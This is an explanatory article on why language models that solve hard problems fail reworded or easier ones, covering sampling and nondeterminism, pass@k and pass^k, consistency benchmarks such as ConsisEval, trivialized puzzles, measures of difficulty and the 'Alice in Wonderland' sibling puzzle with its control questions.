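# Why language models that solve hard problems fail reworded and easier ones

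## How language models are tested, and what counts as the same or an easier task

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, and people use it to answer questions, write software and, recently, prove theorems. A model may solve a problem but fail when someone rewords it, changes a name or number in it, or replaces it with an easier one. This is called brittleness, which means a change in whether a model succeeds when a task changes in a way that should not matter, or becomes easier. When a model solves a harder question but misses an easier one, the failure is a hard-to-easy inconsistency, especially if solving the harder question requires solving the easier one.

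The most striking successes of 2026 were in mathematics. On 20 May OpenAI (2026) published a disproof of a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős expected the number to grow barely faster than n. The model, which OpenAI had not trained specifically for mathematics, found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for a fixed δ above zero. Thomas Bloom, one of the mathematicians who examined the proof, recalls in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that he had put the problem on a "top ten" list of Erdős's questions only a month earlier. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 that bears on how often prime numbers occur. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams,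 2026) reports that he worked with the company's model Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Three days after that, a team at Google published a set of 544 everyday questions in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). One comes with a picture of coffee mugs, and the task is to count the mugs in front that have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, but several models from more than one company got it wrong. This is only a loose comparison, since OpenAI's prover was an internal model and nobody has published its answer to the mug question; a strict comparison has to put both questions to one model. But the general pattern is familiar enough to have a name, "jagged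 intelligence", which the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy popularized in 2024. A year earlier, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues had written of a "jagged frontier" between the tasks AI does well and those it does badly.

### From a prompt to an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program then picks one token at random, weighted by those probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens come up more often, while at temperature zero the program should always pick the most probable token, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. If a model gives "4" a probability of 70% at the point that decides its answer, and "5" most of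 the remainder, a user who asks the same question ten times at ordinary settings will probably see both answers.

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, which should make its output repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes this problem in commercial services. In the company's experiment, summarised in *GYROval* (2026), 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero on a large open model produced 80 different completions. The main cause is variation in batch size. A server processes many users' prompts together in batches, and the batch size varies with the load, according to a passage from the study quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. A different batch size can change the order in which the machine adds numbers, which can change how the results are rounded. When two tokens are almost tied,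 a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and all the text after that point may differ. When the engineers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected it, all 1,000 completions were identical.

Running a model at temperature zero makes its answers identical across runs, but not necessarily more informative. If a model has a 60% chance of producing the right one-word answer to a question, it scores 60% over many ordinary runs but 100% at temperature zero, where it always gives its most likely answer. If the chance is 40% and a wrong answer is more likely, it scores 0%. The score then depends on chance through which questions are chosen, rather than through variation between runs. *GYROval* quotes a warning about this from the statistician Evan Miller.

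Developers train a reasoning model to write out intermediate steps, often at length, and then use them to produce its answer. The model can split a problem into parts, try an approach, find an error and start over. More steps take more computing time, and after checking the unit distance proof, OpenAI measured how often its models succeeded on the problem with different amounts of computing time. The steps are still sampled, like any other text the model writes. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, cites findings that accuracy varies by a few points between repeated runs at nominally fixed settings, and that it varies most for reasoning models, because an early difference can grow over a long chain of steps. Some reasoning models cannot be set to temperature zero.

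### From answers to a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Testers put each question to the model, mark the answer right or wrong, and report the share that is right. Marking multiple-choice questions is trivial because the answer is one letter. For free-text answers, testers need a rule for extracting the final answer, or a person or second model to judge it. Some testers run each question once, while others run it several times and average the results. The average success rate of a single attempt is called pass@1.

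The score doesn't show which questions the model missed or whether it would miss the same ones again. Angelina Wang of Cornell University, in Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026), adds that benchmarks test particular tasks and knowledge well but not the underlying traits. A score of 95% in arithmetic lets us infer a lot about a schoolchild, because generations of teachers have seen how arithmetic skills go together in children. Whether a language model's score supports similar inferences is disputed.

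Rising scores have also led test designers to write harder questions. Models passed 90% on popular benchmarks, which left little room to tell the best ones apart. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors therefore used questions at the edge of human knowledge in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Such questions help rank strong models but don't show whether those models still make elementary mistakes.

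A high score can also result from contamination, the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Developers gather text from the internet, where benchmarks circulate, so a model may reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out. The usual defences are to write new questions and to keep most of them private. Kelly and colleagues did both, releasing about a fifth of their prompts. Another defence is to alter the old questions. A variant, meaning a version with changed wording, names, numbers or layout that needs the same solution, is less likely to appear word for word in the training data. Memorised answers are one possible reason for a lower score on variants, but the model may instead have learned the method and apply it inconsistently, and it takes further evidence to tell which. Simple memorisation cannot explain the disproof of Erdős's conjecture,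 because there was no solution to memorise.

### Right once and right every time

Two measures use repeated runs. Pass@k is the share of questions a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share it answers correctly in all k attempts. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, and the runs are independent, that question contributes 1 − (1 − p)^k to pass@k and p^k to pass^k. Each measure's benchmark score is the average of these values over all questions.

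Two models can get the same ordinary score in different ways. Model A might have a 97% chance of answering each question correctly, independently on each attempt, while Model B always answers the same 97% of questions correctly and always misses the other 3%.

| | One run | At least once in 4 | All of 4 | All of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 97% | over 99.99% | 88.5% | 73.7% |
| Model B | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |

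Suppose two models each miss an average of three questions per run on a 100-question benchmark. Model A's mistakes fall at random, so after four runs it will have missed eleven or twelve questions at least once, though it can answer nearly all 100. Model B misses the same three every time. Taking the majority answer over repeated runs would fix nearly all of A's mistakes but none of B's, although a user who knew B's three bad questions could avoid them. Real models fall between the two. For a model that averages 97%, pass^4 (the share of questions answered correctly in all four runs) lies between A's 88.5% and B's 97%. The gap between pass^4 and pass@4 (the share answered correctly at least once) shows how much of the failure comes from inconsistency.

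In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model ten times whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. GPT-5 was right seven times and 33 models were never right, so this one question shows both kinds of fault. GPT-5's result also illustrates how testers estimate pass@k and pass^k when they have more than k runs. There are 210 ways to pick four of its ten runs. Only three runs were wrong, so every pick includes at least one correct run, and the pass@4 estimate is 100%. All four runs are correct in only 35 of the picks, so the pass^4 estimate is one in six. With only ten runs, the pass^4 estimate could easily be far off.

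Kelly and colleagues connect the two measures to a model's capability ceiling, which is the hardest thing it can do at least sometimes, and its reliability floor, which is how consistently it succeeds on elementary tasks. A proof of an open problem belongs to the ceiling. The model has to get it right only once, and if mathematicians or a proof checker can tell a valid proof from an invalid one, they can discard the failed attempts. People who ask a model to count coffee mugs don't check the answer that way, because they asked in order to avoid counting the mugs themselves. Some of the contrast between theorems and mugs therefore comes from judging proofs by the best attempt and counts by every attempt, although a Model B would get the mug count wrong under either standard.

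### Same meaning, same structure, easier task

Chance also complicates any comparison between two questions. Suppose a tester rewords a thousand questions for Model A, and the rewording has no effect on its chance of answering correctly. If the model answers each version once, it will get about 29 questions right in the original wording and wrong in the new one, and about 29 the other way round. A handful of such pairs, each from a single run, is therefore not evidence of brittleness. Even when repeated runs have established a real difference, it still matters how the two tasks are related and who judged that.

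A paraphrase changes only the wording and keeps the meaning and the answer. For ordinary prose, human raters read both versions and judge whether a competent reader would understand them the same way. Raters can miss small differences in meaning. "Three of the boxes are empty" and "only three of the boxes are empty" look interchangeable, but the second also means that the other boxes are not empty. If the question is about those other boxes, a model that changes its answer is reading correctly. Some researchers deliberately use such differences to build a minimal pair, two questions separated by one small edit that changes the correct answer.

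For mathematics in a formal language, a logician or a program can replace the raters. Before certifying the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities had to isolate the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics, and use two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Restated theorems rarely match so closely. Any two proved theorems pass the looser test that each follows logically from the other, because a proved theorem follows from any assumption. A restatement is a fair variant only if getting from one version to the other takes little work, and how little is a matter of judgement.

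Other variants keep the structure and change the numbers. They are made from a template, which is a question with blanks for names and numbers, such as one asking for the total cost of some number of pens at a given price. The template's author decides once that every version needs the same solution, and a program fills in the blanks and computes the answers. This guarantees only that every version takes the same sequence of steps. Three pens at 4 cents and 387 pens at 46 cents both need one multiplication, but few people would call them equally hard. Even small numbers can matter. Stanford HAI mentions models answering that 2.11 is greater than 2.9. A template for comparing decimals could just as easily produce 2.4 and 2.9, but reading the digits after the point as whole numbers gives a wrong answer only for the pair with 2.11, because 11 is greater than 9. A lower score on new numbers may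 therefore reflect harder arithmetic, and a good study controls for this.

An easier task may also be part of a harder one. The clearest example is from *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, in which Bhatia (2026) trained a small model of the ChatGPT type on a million solutions of the 15 puzzle, where the player slides numbered tiles into order. The model solved 99.9% of randomly scrambled boards that it had not met in training. Given a board one move from completion, it made a few moves and then tried to move a tile that was blocked. Under the rules of the game, every solution of a scrambled board passes through a board one move from completion, so the harder task always includes the easier one. The two situations still differ for the model. In a long solution, the nearly finished board follows a record of earlier moves, but here it was the starting position. Starting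 positions within 20 moves of the goal are so rare, about one in three million, that a million random ones will probably include none.

The mug question and the unit-distance problem have no such link, because the proof doesn't require counting mugs. The claim that counting is easier rests on what people find easy. Kelly and colleagues made this judgement explicit by requiring reviewers to agree that a question was simple to explain, that people could solve it without special knowledge, and that failure by a leading model would look absurd. Human intuition is a reasonable guide to what users will expect of a model, but a much less reliable guide to what should be easy for one. Olawale Salaudeen of Schmidt Sciences, one of the organisers of the workshop that Stanford HAI describes, thinks the traits that explain AI models' behaviour probably differ greatly from human ones. If so, a model's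 failure on the mug question is not a logical inconsistency, but it is harder to excuse a model that solves a problem and fails a step the solution needs.

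## Paired questions in which the harder one was solved and the easier one missed

To catch a model failing a step it can evidently perform, testers need pairs of questions in which solving the hard one includes solving the easy one. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ConsisEval, a benchmark of 732 such pairs. Its easy questions come from three public benchmarks: 298 three-step school math word problems, 164 requests for a short Python function, and 270 instruction-following requests with a single condition that a program can check, such as writing a riddle without commas.

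GPT-4 then drafted several harder versions of each question. Human annotators kept the best draft and checked its answer. They also checked that the hard question required all the steps or knowledge needed for the easy one, plus something more. If a draft failed either check, the annotators rewrote it.

The ordering is strictest in instruction-following. The hard version of the riddle request asks for a riddle without commas that is also at least six sentences long, so any text that satisfies it satisfies the easy request too. In mathematics, solving the hard question normally includes finding the easy answer. In one pair, four painters work on a mansion for three-eighths of a day, every day for three weeks. The easy question asks how many hours each painter worked. Three-eighths of a day is 9 hours, so each painter worked 189 hours over the 21 days. The hard question adds that each painter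 earns 80 yuan an hour, and asks how much of a 70,000-yuan budget remains. Four painters at 189 hours each cost 60,480 yuan, which leaves 9,520.

GPT-4 answered the hard question correctly and worked out the 189 hours per painter on the way. On the easy question it also reached 189, but treated this as the whole team's total, divided it by four and answered 47.25.

### The consistency score and its baseline

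For pair number i, let P(aᵢ) be the probability that a model solves the easy question in one attempt, and P(bᵢ) the probability that it solves the hard one. The consistency score of Yang and colleagues is the probability that the model solves the easy question given that it has solved the hard one:

CS = Σ P(aᵢ)P(bᵢ) / Σ P(bᵢ)

The model answers the questions in a pair separately, so neither result affects the other and the two probabilities can be multiplied. Pairs in which the model usually solves the hard question carry the most weight.

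Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 hard questions and 57 of their 60 easy partners, for a score of 95%. The meaning of that score depends on the other 40 pairs. If the model solves only 13 of those 40 easy questions, solving a hard question is a strong sign that it will also solve the easy one. If it solves 38 of the 40, it gets 95% of the easy questions right whether or not it solved their partners, so solving the hard question gives no information about the easy one. A model with a 5% chance of error on any easy question would miss three out of 60 on average, so random errors alone could explain the three misses.

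Yang and colleagues address this with a relative consistency score, which places the consistency score between two limits. The lower limit is the model's accuracy on all the easy questions, which the consistency score would equal if the results on the two questions in a pair were unrelated. The upper limit is the score of an imaginary model with the same average accuracies, for which the step up in difficulty is the same in every pair. The relative score is the consistency score's distance from the lower limit divided by the distance between the limits. It is zero in the example where the model solves 95% of all easy questions. Both limits are rules of thumb. The researchers also derived strict mathematical limits, but these were too loose to be useful, sometimes running from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

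They tested 19 models, the newest from early 2024. The table shows six of them. Each cell gives, as percentages, accuracy on easy questions, consistency score and accuracy on hard questions, in that order. The first two figures are the ones to compare.

| Model | Programming (easy / score / hard) | Instructions (easy / score / hard) | Mathematics (easy / score / hard) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
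| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.5 / 88.1 / 80.8 | 84.2 / 91.8 / 74.4 | 96.2 / 96.8 / 92.8 | 92.2 |
| Llama3-70B | 73.9 / 84.3 / 69.2 | 86.7 / 94.4 / 74.7 | 94.9 / 96.9 / 80.8 | 91.9 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 81.1 / 85.5 / 79.0 | 87.7 / 93.4 / 78.0 | 96.5 / 96.6 / 93.7 | 91.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.4 / 81.2 / 62.3 | 76.1 / 88.6 / 53.0 | 86.9 / 90.7 / 65.6 | 86.8 |
| Llama2-70B | 34.5 / 74.7 / 20.7 | 56.6 / 81.0 / 36.3 | 70.5 / 83.7 / 23.2 | 79.8 |
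| Baichuan2-7B | 12.4 / 43.0 / 8.8 | 29.9 / 60.0 / 12.1 | 28.4 / 50.1 / 5.0 | 51.0 |

GPT-4 had the highest average score, 92.2%. On average, it missed 11.4% of all easy questions and 7.8% of those whose hard partner it had solved, so success on the hard question helped only a little to predict success on the easy one. For Claude-3 Opus in mathematics, it hardly helped. The model's score was almost identical to its accuracy on the easy questions, and its relative score was 0.6%. A model that misses about one easy question in thirty, whether or not it solved the hard partner, would get the same result, so this doesn't mean that Claude had a special weakness for easy questions.

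Stronger models generally had higher consistency scores, partly because the baseline for the score is itself an accuracy, which is higher for stronger models. Yang and colleagues cite Claude-3 Opus as an exception because it beat GPT-4 in mathematics but scored lower on consistency, though the difference of 0.2 points is too small to support a conclusion. A clearer exception is Llama2-70B, which followed instructions more accurately than the smaller Llama2-13B but had a lower consistency score (81.0% against 84.2%). The relative score can reverse the ranking. In programming it was 81.5% for Llama2-70B and 34.8% for GPT-4, because Llama2-70B solved few hard questions, and its rare successes on them strongly predicted success on the easy ones.

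The relative scores of the best models are also rough estimates. The researchers drew 20 answers per question from small models, but with large or paid ones they stopped after three if at least one was right. When they checked one small model, its consistency score settled after about five answers per question, but its relative score took about fifteen. They considered a more direct measure, the share of pairs in which a model is at least as likely to solve the easy question as the hard one, but dropped it because it takes too many runs when the two probabilities are close.

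Contamination can also raise the score, because the easy questions were public and could leak into training data, while the hard ones were new. Yang and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that a quarter of the programming benchmark had leaked into GPT-4's training data, so the models may be less consistent than the table suggests.

On some individual pairs, GPT-4 was more likely to solve the hard question than the easy one. The researchers present five from mathematics, each with a different kind of mistake. In the painters' case, GPT-4 used a number that the easy question didn't need. In the second, it mistook Thursday's dance practice for Tuesday's, and in the third it made an error solving an equation. In the fourth, it gave the price of the tickets when the expected answer was the cost of the whole trip, and in the fifth it miscounted a number of days by one.

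The wording of the questions partly explains the last two failures. The trip question asks how much "travel" costs, right after giving the price of "tickets for travel", whereas the hard version mentions total travel expenses. The other easy question asks how many days a beanstalk that doubles in height daily will take to outgrow a window. The answer is three, and the hard version mentions the third day after planting. In both pairs the added text makes the hard question clearer, so a careful person might also solve it and miss the easy one. Yang and colleagues assume that people would score 100% if they weren't careless, but they didn't test any people.

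### Looking for a level of difficulty without errors

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) looked for a level of difficulty below which users can trust a model. They tested 32 GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models released between 2020 and 2023 on five tasks: adding numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambling anagrams of 3 to 20 letters, naming the largest city within a given distance of another, answering science questions from basic to graduate level, and transforming information, for example by shortening the talks in an agenda and moving everything else forward.

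For four of the tasks, the researchers looked for a measurable feature that tracks how hard people find a question. They used the number of carries for addition, the number of letters for anagrams, and how little known the city is for the city task. For transformations, they combined the length of the text with the amount of editing. The science questions already had human ratings. The researchers then surveyed people, mostly non-experts, and used the answers to convert all these measures to one scale from 0 to 100, the percentage of people the participants would expect to fail. On this scale, adding 24,427 and 7,120 has a difficulty of about 35, and unscrambling "efe" has a difficulty of about 18.

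Each model answered every question in 15 natural phrasings at temperature zero. Accuracy fell as human-judged difficulty rose, so people's expectations were a useful guide. But Zhou and colleagues found no range of difficulty in which errors were unlikely. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest questions, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty. GPT-4 came closest to having such a range, with almost perfect accuracy on science questions up to medium difficulty.

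In the study, the larger and more heavily trained models gave more correct answers overall but didn't improve much on easy questions. Their behaviour got worse on questions they couldn't answer. Early models often produced something that was plainly not an answer, while later ones gave a plausible wrong one. In a second survey, people who checked the models' answers often accepted wrong ones. The models' errors and the checkers' errors were both rare only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. Andreas Kaltenbrunner of the UOC, a university in Catalonia, commented on the study for Science Media Centre Spain and described its claim as larger models becoming less reliable on simpler questions, which is broader than the measurements support.

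This inconsistency is weaker than the one in ConsisEval because, although a 100-digit addition may contain many small additions, a graduate chemistry question doesn't contain the basic science question that a model misses. Both papers also tested models that are now old. Zhou and colleagues left out models that use tools or elaborate reasoning. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later added an online collection of dozens of similar failures by newer models, including OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They selected only failures, so the collection doesn't show how common such failures were.

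### Well-known puzzles made trivial

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) report rates for reasoning models. They took 97 well-known puzzles and made each one trivial with a small edit. In one original, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all become the same colour, and proving it takes some ingenuity. The edited version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and all of them end up maroon.

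For the 64 puzzles with short answers, the researchers also moved the trivial version to a new setting. For example, the chameleons became supporters of three football clubs, two of which had equal numbers of supporters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | 97 originals | 97 trivial versions | 64 originals | 64 trivial versions | 64 in a new setting |
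|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 73 | 75 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 58 | 33 | 52 |

On the full set, every model did worse on the trivial versions. The gap was much smaller for o3 than for GPT-4o, and o3 had no gap on the 64 puzzles with short answers. All nine models that were also tested with a new setting did better in it. Changing chameleons into football supporters shouldn't help if the models couldn't do the easy reasoning. o3 improved by only about three questions, so the evidence comes from the improvement across all nine models rather than from o3 alone.

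On 22 of the 97 trivial puzzles, o1 gave a wrong answer with almost exactly the reasoning that solves the original puzzle, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 20. Many of the trivial puzzles differ from their originals in only a small detail. Solving the original doesn't involve solving the trivial version, and a model may fail because it mistakes one for the other. These pairs are therefore better evidence about careless reading of familiar-looking questions than ConsisEval's pairs, which are more useful for studying missing steps.

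### Difficulty for people, for models and for algorithms

All these tests depend on a judgement that one question is easier than another. An alternative is to let the models decide. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, collected the published results of more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks, and estimated difficulty with a method from educational testing called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, chosen so that the probability of a correct answer fits the results:

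P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

When a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, the model has an even chance of answering correctly. The difficulty estimates also predicted the accuracy of newer models that weren't used to produce them, so models broadly agree on what is hard. But the estimates agreed poorly with human measures of difficulty such as school grade, expert ratings and answer length. On the school problems from which ConsisEval drew its mathematics, the number of reasoning steps had a rank correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). On a benchmark of competition problems, the correlation was −0.08. The number of steps is therefore a reasonable guide to difficulty for models in ConsisEval's arithmetic, but not in mathematics generally.

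This seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues, who found that difficulty for humans predicted accuracy well. But the two studies covered very different ranges of difficulty. Almost any measure will rank a two-digit sum as easier than a 100-digit one. Questions within a single school benchmark differ less in difficulty, and a question's grade level is only a rough guide to how many people get it wrong.

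Actual human results predict models' misses better than such stand-ins do, but they still leave a lot unexplained. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models with 10,000 human solvers per puzzle of the *New York Times* game Spelling Bee, in which players form words from a few given letters. The rank correlation between difficulty for humans and the models' misses was about 0.3 for most of the open Qwen models, and just over 0.4 for GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku. It was no higher for larger Qwen models than for small ones.

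More dramatic claims about newer models call for caution. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports 85.71% accuracy on problems that only 18% of people solved, but 0% on problems that 31% solved and 28.57% on problems that 46% solved. The figures 85.71% and 28.57% equal six sevenths and two sevenths, which suggests that each result is based on very few answers. In the paper's own tests, neither the 0% nor the 28.57% result differed significantly from human accuracy.

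People also call a task easy when its only difficulty is its length. Malek and colleagues asked models which of four sets of true-or-false values makes a logical formula true. o1 was always right when the formula was nested four levels deep, but only 35% of the time at twelve levels, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. Each step is as simple as before, but a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a hundred steps without error only 37% of the time. This explains failures on long tasks that people find tedious, but not GPT-4's trouble with the painters question, where it failed the shorter task.

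Models' internal activity also contains information about how hard people find a problem, even though the models' own mistakes don't follow that difficulty. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) fitted simple formulas to predict a problem's difficulty from the internal activity of 60 models as they read it. For competition mathematics, the best formula's ranking was close to the one based on human results, with a correlation of 0.88. For school problems whose difficulty ratings came from models' results, the best correlation was 0.58. The two sets contain different problems, so the source of the ratings may not fully explain the gap. Asking models to estimate difficulty works less well. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models' estimates of how hard test questions are for students matched one another more closely than they matched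 the students' results, and tended to overestimate how well the students would do.

How difficulty is measured matters for training too. Yang and colleagues trained Llama3-8B further on 2,500 school problems, which they sorted into easy and hard by the number of steps. The model's consistency generally rose with the share of hard problems, although a mix of 80% hard and 20% easy worked better than hard problems alone. Kordi and colleagues sorted problems by how hard models found them, and trained seven models on one narrow band of difficulty at a time. The benefit shrank as the test questions got easier or harder than that band, and accuracy sometimes fell below that of the model before this training. The two experiments measured different things, but neither gives developers a reason to drop easy problems from training.

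A third measure of difficulty, from computer science, is the amount of work an algorithm needs. Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, used logical formulas and asked whether any choice of true and false for the variables makes the whole formula true. If none does, the formula is unsatisfiable, and a program called a solver has to rule out every possibility. The number of dead ends it meets measures its effort. Verma built two families of unsatisfiable formulas closely matched in size. At about 60 variables, the solver met 51 times as many dead ends in one family as in the other.

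If that difficulty carried over to language models, they should have done better on the family that was easier for the solver. Llama 3.3 did better by 20 points and Mistral Large 3 by 17, but Llama 4 did worse by 32. Overall, the difference was 1.7 points, well within chance. The 51-fold gap overstates how much the two families differed in this test, because Verma gave the models formulas of only 12 to 30 variables, and the solver's gap was about 3.5-fold up to 24 variables and reached tenfold only at 36. The models also had only two answers to choose from, so a bias toward one can outweigh any effect of difficulty. Llama 4, for example, got every random satisfiable formula right and every random unsatisfiable one wrong.

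The reasoning model Nemotron 3 Ultra had a similar problem. It was right on all the satisfiable formulas but less than 4% accurate on the unsatisfiable family that was easiest for the solver. Every answer it gave on that family used its full allowance of 16,384 tokens, so a larger allowance might have changed that result.

Verma also ran a comparison in which the difficulty provably stayed the same. Each formula encodes the impossible claim that every pigeon in a group can have its own hole when there is one fewer hole than pigeons. Verma took five sizes of this formula and made 15 variants of each by renaming the variables and shuffling the order. These changes cannot, in principle, make the problem harder to solve, because swapping the names turns any proof for one version into an equally long proof for another. Llama 3.3 was right on all five standard versions but on only 6.7% of the variants.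 Llama 4 was wrong on all five standard versions and also right on 6.7% of the variants.

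## The puzzle about Alice's brothers and sisters

Renaming the variables in Verma's formulas provably left them as hard as before. In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar control in plain English. Their puzzle gives Alice three brothers and six sisters and asks how many sisters her brother has. His sisters are Alice and her six sisters, so the answer is seven. In general, if Alice has M sisters, the answer is M + 1, however many brothers she has. Researchers call the puzzle AIW, after the paper's title.

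### One template, four sets of numbers

The researchers filled in the template in four ways. Besides the version with six sisters, they used 2 sisters and 4 brothers (the answer is 3), 4 sisters and 1 brother (5), and 1 sister and 4 brothers (2). Each version came with one of three instructions: to solve the problem, to think carefully and double-check before answering, or to write only the answer.

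The researchers collected at least 30 answers for each combination of model, puzzle version and instruction. If X of n answers are correct, the estimated success rate is p = X/n, with a variance of p(1 − p)/n. With 30 answers, the standard error is at most about 9 percentage points, so chance can't explain a change in the success rate from nearly 0% to nearly 100%.

However, the temperature was 0.1, which exaggerates small preferences almost as much as temperature zero does. In a choice between two tokens, a 60% chance of picking the right one at temperature 1 becomes about 98%, and a 40% chance becomes about 2%. Some of the swings might be smaller at ordinary settings, although the researchers say control runs with other settings showed the same main pattern.

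The table gives each model's success rate, averaged over the four versions and three instructions, next to its published score on GSM8K, the benchmark of school word problems from which ConsisEval took its easy mathematics questions.

| Model | AIW puzzle (%) | School word problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65 | 95.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43 | 95.0 |
| GPT-4 | 37 | 92.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 30 | 56.8 |
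| Llama 3 70B | 5 | 93.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 | 92.3 |
| Mistral Large | 1 | 81.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 0 | 79.5 |
| Command R+ | 0 | 70.7 |

Without the answer-only instruction, the top three models averaged 59%, 51% and 48% correct. Most models did far worse. The researchers estimate that guessing a small number would be right about 10% of the time.

Accuracy varied widely between versions of the puzzle, which the averages don't show. GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had one sister and almost always wrong when she had four, whichever instruction it received. Those two versions also differ in whether the brothers or the sisters come first, but order can't be the whole explanation. In a test that added the words "Alice is female", GPT-4o was nearly always right with two sisters and much less accurate with four, although both versions mention the sisters first.

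When models failed, they usually gave the number of Alice's sisters and left out Alice. In 60 attempts at the version with four sisters, GPT-4o's most common answer was four, so taking the majority answer would make the result worse. On a single version, GPT-4o behaves much like Model B from the first section, which always misses the same questions, and its ability to solve the puzzle shows only when the numbers are changed.

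Llama 2 70B owes its 30% almost entirely to the version with four sisters. To keep such a model from ranking above a steadier one, the researchers proposed a robustness score R. It multiplies the average success rate by a measure of how evenly the successes are spread over the K versions:

R = average(pᵢ) × [−(1/log K) Σ xᵢ log xᵢ], where xᵢ = pᵢ / Σ pⱼ

The term in square brackets is 1 when all rates are equal and 0 when all the successes come from one version. A model with rates of 100%, 0%, 0% and 0% scores 0, while one with 25% on every version scores 0.25. A single bad version pulls the score only slightly below the average, though. Rates of 100%, 100%, 100% and 20% give 0.73, compared with an average of 0.80.

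### Control questions

A model might fail the puzzle because it misreads the numbers, can't work out family relationships or can't add. To test these explanations, the researchers kept the opening sentence and changed the question. In one control, the question is how many brothers Alice's sister has, and the answer is the number of brothers already given. In another, the question is how many siblings Alice has, which requires adding the two numbers. In the third, the question is how many girls there are in total, and the answer is M + 1, as in the original puzzle.

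Most models were right nearly every time on all three controls, over 60 attempts per version, and the large swings mostly disappeared. Even Command R+, which never solved the puzzle, did well. The question about girls is the most informative because the model has to notice that Alice is a girl and count her. In the version with four sisters and one brother, this question has the same opening sentence as the puzzle. A model could therefore correctly count five girls in the family and still answer that the only boy has four sisters instead of five.

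These results rule out trouble with reading the sentence, recognising Alice's sex or adding one. Models may still have trouble seeing Alice as one of her brother's sisters. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) describes this difficulty as a change of perspective, in which Alice changes from the person whose relatives are listed to one of the relatives. None of the controls tests this properly. The question about Alice's sister changes the perspective, but a model can answer it by copying a number.

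A missing step of this kind would explain all of Command R+'s results but not GPT-4's, because GPT-4 would then also have failed the version with one sister. The researchers read the better models' correct answers and found that the reasoning behind them was correct too. GPT-4 could evidently take the step but did so reliably only for some numbers.

Adding the words "Alice is female", which repeat what "she" already implies, raised average success, especially for Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2 72B. Adding 60 to every number of brothers and sisters lowered average success for most models. In both experiments, success still differed greatly between versions of the puzzle.

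### Cousins, and confident mistakes

A harder version, AIW+, asks about cousins. In one example, Alice has one sister and one brother. Her mother has two brothers and a childless sister, and this aunt has six nephews and nieces. Three of them are Alice and her siblings, so the other three are cousins. Alice's father has two sisters and a brother, and this uncle has two sons and five nephews and nieces. Three of the five are again Alice and her siblings, so the other two are cousins, and the uncle's two sons bring the total on the father's side to four. Alice's sister therefore has seven cousins.

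GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus averaged less than 20% on this version, while OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview was right nearly every time. The wording is less clear than in the original because the sentence about the childless sister begins with "She", which could refer to Alice or her mother. The puzzle has an answer only if it refers to the mother. Some failures may come from this ambiguity, though o1-preview's success shows that a model can find the intended reading.

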